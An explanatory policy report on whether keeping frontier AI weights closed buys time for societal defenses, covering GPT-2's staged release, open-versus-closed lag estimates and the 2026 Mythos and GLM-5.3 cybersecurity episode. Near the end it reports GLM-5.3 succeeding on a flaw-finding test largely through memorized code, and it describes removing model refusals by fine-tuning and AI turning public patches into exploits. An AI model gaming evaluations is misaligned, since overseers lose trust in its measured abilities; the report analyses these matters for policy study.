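# Closed Frontier Weights as a Way to Buy Time for Societal Defenses

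## Why would keeping model weights private give society time to prepare?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further ("fine-tuning") to change how it behaves. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps the weights and lets people reach the model only through an app or a programming interface.

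Some researchers and AI companies argue that the most capable models, known as frontier models, should stay closed for at least a while. This would give software makers time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare for misuse before comparable models become free to download. Companies that sell access to closed models have an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make one of the fullest cases for it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, but they also warn that firms might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

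### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and so can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers lose these options permanently once the weights are public. People copy the files, pass them on, and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

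Safeguards inside a model do not help much once its weights are public. Seger and colleagues report that a user could switch off the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Some developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove the refusals with further training. Releasing a corrected version helps only if people install it, and someone who wants the harmful function has reason to keep the old copy.

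Releasing a model's weights also spares others the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the rented hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour.

Weights can also leak. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and the weights leaked a week later. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). So keeping weights private gives society time only if developers can secure them, and some may not be able to.

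### Withholding, managed access and never releasing

People often confuse withholding weights with managed access or with never releasing the weights. Withholding weights means only that the public cannot download them. The developer can still let anyone with a credit card use the model, which is how most people use closed models. Under managed access, the developer restricts the model to vetted users or gives some users more access than others. This can include sharing an unreleased model with selected outsiders under a legal agreement, as OpenAI did with research partners in 2019. Never releasing the weights means keeping them private permanently, regardless of what other models the public can download by then.

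To give society time to prepare, a developer has to withhold the model's weights, but not permanently. Once someone else publishes an equally capable model, keeping the older one private gives society no more time. Withholding works much better when defenders have managed access, because they benefit from using the model early.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares permanent controlled access with a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets the weights later. Under the baseline assumptions, the window scores −1.07 on a social welfare scale, against −1.11 for immediate open release with safeguards and −1.46 for permanent control. Commey chose the inputs for illustration, and other plausible inputs change the ranking, so the scores don't justify preferring any policy, but they do show that temporary and permanent holds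 have different results.

### The premises

According to the argument for private weights, a dangerous capability appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and common. Keeping weights private would lengthen the time in between, giving people longer to build defenses.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the largest AI developers tend to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else. Better chips and algorithms keep cutting the cost of reaching any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller developers can therefore afford performance that only the largest could afford before. But the largest developers benefit from the same savings and also spend more,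 so they move on to more capable models.

This tendency has exceptions. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary drug-industry AI tools, which were far from the frontier, could help design chemical weapons. They also note that developers have often discovered what a model can do only after deploying it. If nobody notices a capability while the weights are private, nobody will use that time to prepare for it.

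The shakiest premise is that people can build defenses in time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defense, for example to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But they add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor attackers so heavily that even a superior model does not help enough.

Keeping model weights private gives society more time to prepare because it slows the spread of the model's capabilities. If the weights are published, others can download the model without paying to train it, so its capabilities spread right away instead of when training costs fall. Withholding the weights prevents only this kind of spread. Rivals can still train their own models, thieves can steal the weights, and competitors can train a cheaper model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation.

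### From GPT-2 to adaptation buffers

In 2019, OpenAI temporarily withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, because it worried that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It released the model's four sizes in steps: 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, that the nine months let the company study the risks as the models grew. They also hoped the delay gave others time to "adapt and react". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to buy time, a phrase people have used for the idea since.

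The delay gave four outside research organizations time to study the model. It also gave OpenAI time to build a detector, which caught about 95% of the text from the largest version, but OpenAI judged that too inaccurate to rely on alone. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one student team published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Others had released larger language models before the last step in November, and OpenAI finished its staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it conceded that motivated actors can replicate a language model without any release.

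GPT-2's rollout showed that a developer can release a model in stages. It is weak evidence about whether delay prevents harm, because there was little visible harm to prevent and the main technical defense from that period did not work very well.

Four years later, Seger and colleagues considered the more serious harms of help in making biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open "at least initially", though they did not claim that any model of 2023 was already that risky. They expected that such models might become safe to release as society grew more resilient. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this idea a rule, under which the same capability can fall above or below the risk threshold depending on how well the society receiving it can cope at the time.

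The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Helen Toner's 2025 post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It refers to the period between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Toner is a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board. Advocates of closed weights cite the idea, but Toner was arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely.

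Her objection starts from the falling costs described above. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Anyone trying to restrict a given capability must therefore police more and more people, with less and less success. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking until every owner of a large plot of land came under suspicion.

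Toner mildly favors delaying the release of open weights. She calls the existing pattern, where frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later, "valuable". She endorses limited efforts to push back the date of wide availability, along with better forecasting, which lengthens the buffer by letting people start preparing earlier. She supports withholding weights for a time, provided people use that time, but rejects it as a lasting solution. She also says the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

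### What people would do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and has spread. The paper sorts adaptive measures by where they break the chain that leads to harm. In the case of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attack less likely, for instance through international agreements that help police track and prosecute the attackers. Defense makes an attempted attack fail, for instance because AI tools have already found and patched the vulnerability. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for instance by giving hospitals backup power.

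These measures take very different amounts of time, since a patch needs engineering while an international agreement needs governments to negotiate. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time for such work. But society may not use the extra time. As they point out, it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### A simple model of the head start

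A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Call the head start H:

H = date an open-weight match appears − date defenders get access

Let D be the time a defense takes to build and put in place, counted from the day defenders get access. The period in which anyone can download the capability while the defense is still unfinished is then:

Exposure = max(0, D − H)

Suppose defenders get access to a closed model one month after it first appears, and an open-weight model matches it at five months. The defenders' head start, H, is four months. A fix that takes them three months is ready before the open-weight model appears, but one that takes ten months leaves society exposed for six months.

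| Time the defense takes (D) | Exposure if the weights are public at once | Exposure with a four-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 |
| 10 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 32 months |

The delay can shorten exposure by at most its own length, which is enough to eliminate exposure when a fix is quick but makes little difference when it is slow. Managed access matters because every month that defenders wait for the model reduces H by a month. If they get it only when the public does, H is zero and the developer's secrecy has gained them no time.

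Some defenses do not require the new model. Toner makes this point about disease monitoring and teaching infrastructure operators what to expect. This work can begin as soon as someone sees the capability coming, before any defender has access to the model, so its head start is longer than H.

No single company decides when the head start ends. Suppose company A has the most capable model and never releases its weights, company B publishes an equally capable model in month five, and company C would have published one in month nine. The head start ends in month five. Had B also held back, it would have ended in month nine. A's restraint still helps, since publishing on day one would have ended the head start immediately, but the head start lasts only until the least restrictive capable developer publishes. The GPT-2 replications were an early example of this. The five-month lag in the example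 is within the range of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking ability in mid-2026, and other companies' releases determined that figure.

Attackers may not wait for a public release either. Commey's formal version accounts for this by treating the dates as uncertain. Let defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, let sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and let the window last τ years. The chance that a defense is in place before attackers have a substitute and before the window closes is:

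P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders need just under five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). With a four-month window, the defense would be slightly too slow under the simple model, but allowing for luck on both sides puts P at about 50%. Commey also works out a bleaker case, where defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. Defenders then succeed about 11% of the time with a one-year window, and an endless window would barely improve their chances. A long delay can be nearly useless if the attackers who matter most have another way in.

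### Software and biology

D depends mostly on what needs defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they caution against assuming the same for AI research. Seger and colleagues explain that software is the favorable case because a patch is relatively easy to write, usually removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. For a well-maintained program, D can be shorter than a head start of a few months.

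Plenty of software can't be fixed quickly. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Helen Toner predicted that a disaffected teenager would use a new model to launch an attack long before the thousands of companies running American infrastructure had worked through their very old code. She expects a dangerous transition period even if AI ends up favoring defenders.

Biological defenses are harder still to put in place. One is DNA synthesis screening, where companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences, but it misses orders placed with suppliers that do not take part. Vaccines need research, testing and factories. Toner's list also includes stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for spotting outbreaks. A company cannot deliver any of these overnight as a software update. Figures for D are hard to find. Toner gives no durations and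 says she is no expert in biosecurity, so the common assumption that these defenses take years is based on the kind of work involved rather than on a measurement.

If the assumption is right and defenses take, say, three years to finish, a four-month head start still leaves 32 months of exposure. With the same attackers as in the baseline, Commey's formula then gives only about a 9% chance of finishing in time.

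Part of the interval may also be gone already. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. In August of that year, OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Doing well on a test is far from making a weapon, but on this measure closed models had almost no lead left to use for preparation.

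Withholding weights alone would cover a defense that takes three years to build only if every developer able to match the frontier held back for three years, including those in other countries and those whose business is open models. That begins to look like the nonproliferation regime Toner thinks cannot work. A few months of private weights would therefore help biological defenses only modestly, since that work has to start before the dangerous model exists and continue long after an equivalent is free to download.

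## How soon do open-weight models catch up with closed ones?

The best open-weight models of 2026 could do roughly what closed models had done two to eight months earlier. The range is wide because researchers test different skills and measure the lag differently. How long a head start lasts depends on the capability in question.

### How to measure the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different years on a common scale.

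Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for December 3, because another 29 days had passed and Kimi was still the best open-weight model. This second figure measures how long ago a closed model reached the level of the best model anyone could download that day, so it rises by one every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1 and 177 days behind on December 3.

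The lag at release is the better guide to how long a head start lasted, but it can make the head start look too short. When an open-weight model beats several closed models at once, this method counts only the shortest lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates had been out for 148 days. Unless another open-weight model got there first, defenders had 148 days with Fable 5's abilities and 64 with Fable 5.1's before an open-weight model caught up.

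What counts as a release also matters. People could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the next 12 days, Moonshot could still have cut off anyone who misused it.

All of these figures cover only levels that open-weight models have already matched. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had matched it. Nobody can know the lag for that level until one does. The averages therefore exclude hard-to-copy abilities until someone copies them.

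### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 index points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag, of six to seven months, on the organization's separate index of hacking ability.

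AISI tested hacking directly by giving models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a closed model almost seven months older.

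CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this was nearly a comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lags below are the differences between release dates.

| Published | Source | Measure | Lag |
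|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | All fields, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months (6–10 through most of 2025) |
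| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |

These measurements show no clear trend. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the catch-up time has halved with each generation of AI. Open developers took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasoned at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match the first one they consider a reliable agent. But they measure the time taken to match the first strong model of each period, not the closed models released since, and they compare only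 three periods. Raschka's lags at release go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, then 64 and 175. At most, these numbers show that the lag has been a matter of months for about two years.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train for tests they know about. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing as well as closed models that were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

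To get one number from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then rescales them so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds on any given task.

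The total score hides how much the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varies by test. On a set of high-school math competition problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. The wider gap on PortBench may be a sign that V4 Pro was trained for public tests, but it also partly reflects that the math problems had become too easy to separate good models. V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hard hacking puzzles, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. Whether a test is public and how hard it is both seem to affect the gap, but CAISI's results do not show how much each contributes.

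In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than the leading American developers do, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this, and calls the models "genuinely strong".

The lag also depends on which skill is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it did far worse than that would suggest when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested its hacking. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. Hacking does not always lag more, though. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be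 a poor guide to its hacking ability, since Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The scores are also rough. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159 points, is wider than the 8-point gap it measured.

An open model that matches an older closed model's score may still trail the newest closed models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, it was 3 points behind the best closed model on another Artificial Analysis index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models had come out by then, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in that index from time to time, which may explain part of the wider gap. Similarly, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing,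 said GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier, according to Aspen Digital.

The lag between closed and open-weight models may protect some targets more than others. A defender using the newest model may hold off an attacker using an older one, but a hospital running unpatched software isn't protected by a better model that exists somewhere else.

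### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues trace both facts to the falling cost of performance, which they put in a formula. A developer spends i dollars on computing. Hardware turns the dollars into calculations, and algorithms turn the calculations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and f_a is the performance that algorithms get from a given amount of computing. As both rise, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance. They call this the performance effect, and it keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

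Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time a smaller company can reproduce a dangerous capability, the large developer that reached it first may have a second, more dangerous one. They call the time before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period" and expect it to be short even if the leaders never share their models.

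The leader's advantage in a skill can disappear if that skill has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer improves it usefully. If some dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, followers will catch up completely, and defenders will no longer have a better model to rely on.

But better algorithms probably don't fully explain why the lag is so short. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. At that pace, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two and a half years. Algorithms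 for language models may improve faster, but followers probably also have shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that shorten the delay

One way for open-weight developers to catch up is to read how the leader built its model. A developer that keeps its weights private but publishes its methods saves its rivals the work of discovering those methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Secrecy about methods should lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up, but it cannot stop other developers from working out the same ideas themselves.

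Training materials also spread. Leading American companies pay very high prices for practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Lambert reports that followers later buy the same environments at a steep discount. He expects the newest kinds of work, such as accounting and law, to be harder to copy because the data is more private.

Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, is the most disputed shortcut. It can begin only when the follower can get answers from the model, so selling public access makes it possible even if the weights stay private. Managed access should delay it. How much distillation matters is unclear, and the companies involved all have a stake in the question. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of it, while Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own design work. Lambert thinks people overrate it. The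 Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American agencies and companies had spent two months acting against distillation. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3 and could have collected answers earlier, which weakens this evidence.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. That would make sense if closed models refuse many hacking requests, because models trained on their outputs would then have fewer useful answers to learn from. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of the abilities they restrict.

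Theft differs from the other routes because the thief gets the model at once, possibly before its release, and has little reason to publish it. The measured lag would therefore stay the same even though one of the most capable attackers already had the model. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups among those who might steal weights.

Developers can also catch up faster by starting from published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it kept the same base model and got every gain from further training. Others with enough hardware and data can do the same with any model they download. But some fast followers may simply be skilled, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's speed by saying that the company is very good at building models.

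### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Withholding the weights of a leading model delays public access to its capabilities, even if anyone can download an equally good model within months. If the leader published at once, there would be no delay, and followers could also build on its model. The delay also recurs with each new capability.

The objection is stronger when only one company withholds its weights. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. If one of the two began publishing its weights, the other might gain only weeks for societal defenses by keeping its own closed.

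An attacker who downloads a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year, so an attacker using their own machine may wait longer than the table shows. Renting computing power is cheap, though. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

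Defenders of withholding can reply that the true lag is longer than the measured one, because closed developers finish models well before releasing them. Raschka acknowledges that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues say GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable, the public version. If Mythos already had Fable 5's abilities, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 262 days, or more than eight months, rather than the 148 days measured from Fable 5's release. Open developers also take time to publish a finished model, so the actual lag in abilities is shorter than that.

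Hospitals, software makers and governments cannot use the extra months to prepare for an ability that a company has not disclosed. In the Mythos case, Anthropic had more than eight months. In April, AISI reported a large jump in hacking ability with Mythos Preview, so those who acted on the report had about seven months. Anyone who first learned what the model could do when Fable 5 came out in June had less than five. Heim and Pilz therefore want leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and warn governments early.

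## What did the head start in cybersecurity achieve in 2026?

In 2026, selected defenders had a little under five months with a powerful hacking model before anyone could download one that came close to it. They found tens of thousands of possible software flaws, but where public figures exist, maintainers had fixed only a small share. Nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

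On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic did not make it generally available. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations the model for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). About 50 partners took part in the first weeks, and about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic was still planning that expansion on May 22, so the later group had the model for at most 14 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

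The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play", though he thought the danger was real. He pointed out that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper models that anyone could use, so withholding Mythos Preview could not keep attackers from finding those flaws. But turning a flaw into an attack is harder for an AI than finding it, and defenders only need to find and fix it. Schneier expected defenders' advantage to shrink as stronger models became public.

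On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

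August 28, two weeks after the announcement, was 143 days after April 7. Z.ai's own partners had far less time, only two weeks with GLM-5.3. That was perhaps enough for one round of fixes, since Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

### What defenders fixed

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the rival model, credits Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The figure comes from Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and is the combined number of flaws that the partners found and rated high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, and said it could not yet describe their findings in full without putting users at risk.

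Some of the partners moved fast. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Companies like these own their code, pay people to maintain it and can send updates to their customers.

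Much of the internet also runs on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Separately from the partners' work, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows how many flaws maintainers had been told about and how many they had patched by May 22. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

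| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Most of the possible flaws are still unchecked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. The other 3,225 reports that maintainers received had no outside check and may include false alarms.

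Late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, is a better date for judging the head start. Garrity (2026) examined the figures around then in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's headline count was 421 patched flaws out of 26,153 possible ones, but it listed only 202 as fixed in its ledger of individual findings, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. He also found that Claude had overrated the flaws' severity. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

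The patch counts may be too low, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers after finding that many were duplicates, according to *About this dashboard* (2026).

Even so, the delay was mostly due to a shortage of people to fix the flaws. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491, while the number of patches rose by only 532, or about three patches a day. At that pace, fixing the 4,458 flaws still open would take nearly four years, though some will turn out not to need fixing. A flaw that takes two weeks to fix can wait much longer in the queue, so in the simple model, D was short for one flaw but much longer than H for all the flaws together.

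Companies working on their own code did not face this queue. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was already generally available, so these fixes did not depend on early access to Mythos Preview.

An attacker with a similar model can still find a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Other people were already finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Anthropic's totals do not measure installation.

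### How close GLM-5.3 came

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which asks a model to find and confirm known vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai's previous model had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench two months earlier.

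In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. That is close to the 143 days between the two releases.

Anthropic's comparison, published on September 29, found a smaller gap between the two models. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, gives the counts as 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts each. That difference is too small to show that either model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time if every attempt were independent. Anthropic sells closed models and competes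 with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how dangerous GLM-5.3 looks, but its result also means that its own withheld model had lost its lead on this test.

Irregular, an AI security company, found a much wider gap between GLM-5.3 and newer closed models. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a series of dependent steps, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

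Tests like these can also overstate a model's ability. In another experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what someone has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were there from the start. Irregular had also seen memorization help closed models, so it isn't clear whether it makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller or larger.

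Testers also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. So by September, attackers could download a model close to the one Glasswing's partners had received in April, though defenders with access to the newest closed models still had better tools.

### How published fixes can help attackers

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is usually public before users receive the update. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong, while users are still running the flawed version. The interval before the update arrives is called the patch gap. Attackers have long known about it, but exploiting it used to take considerable skill and time.

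Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The team imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the model could use only what was public when that version came out, and it had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

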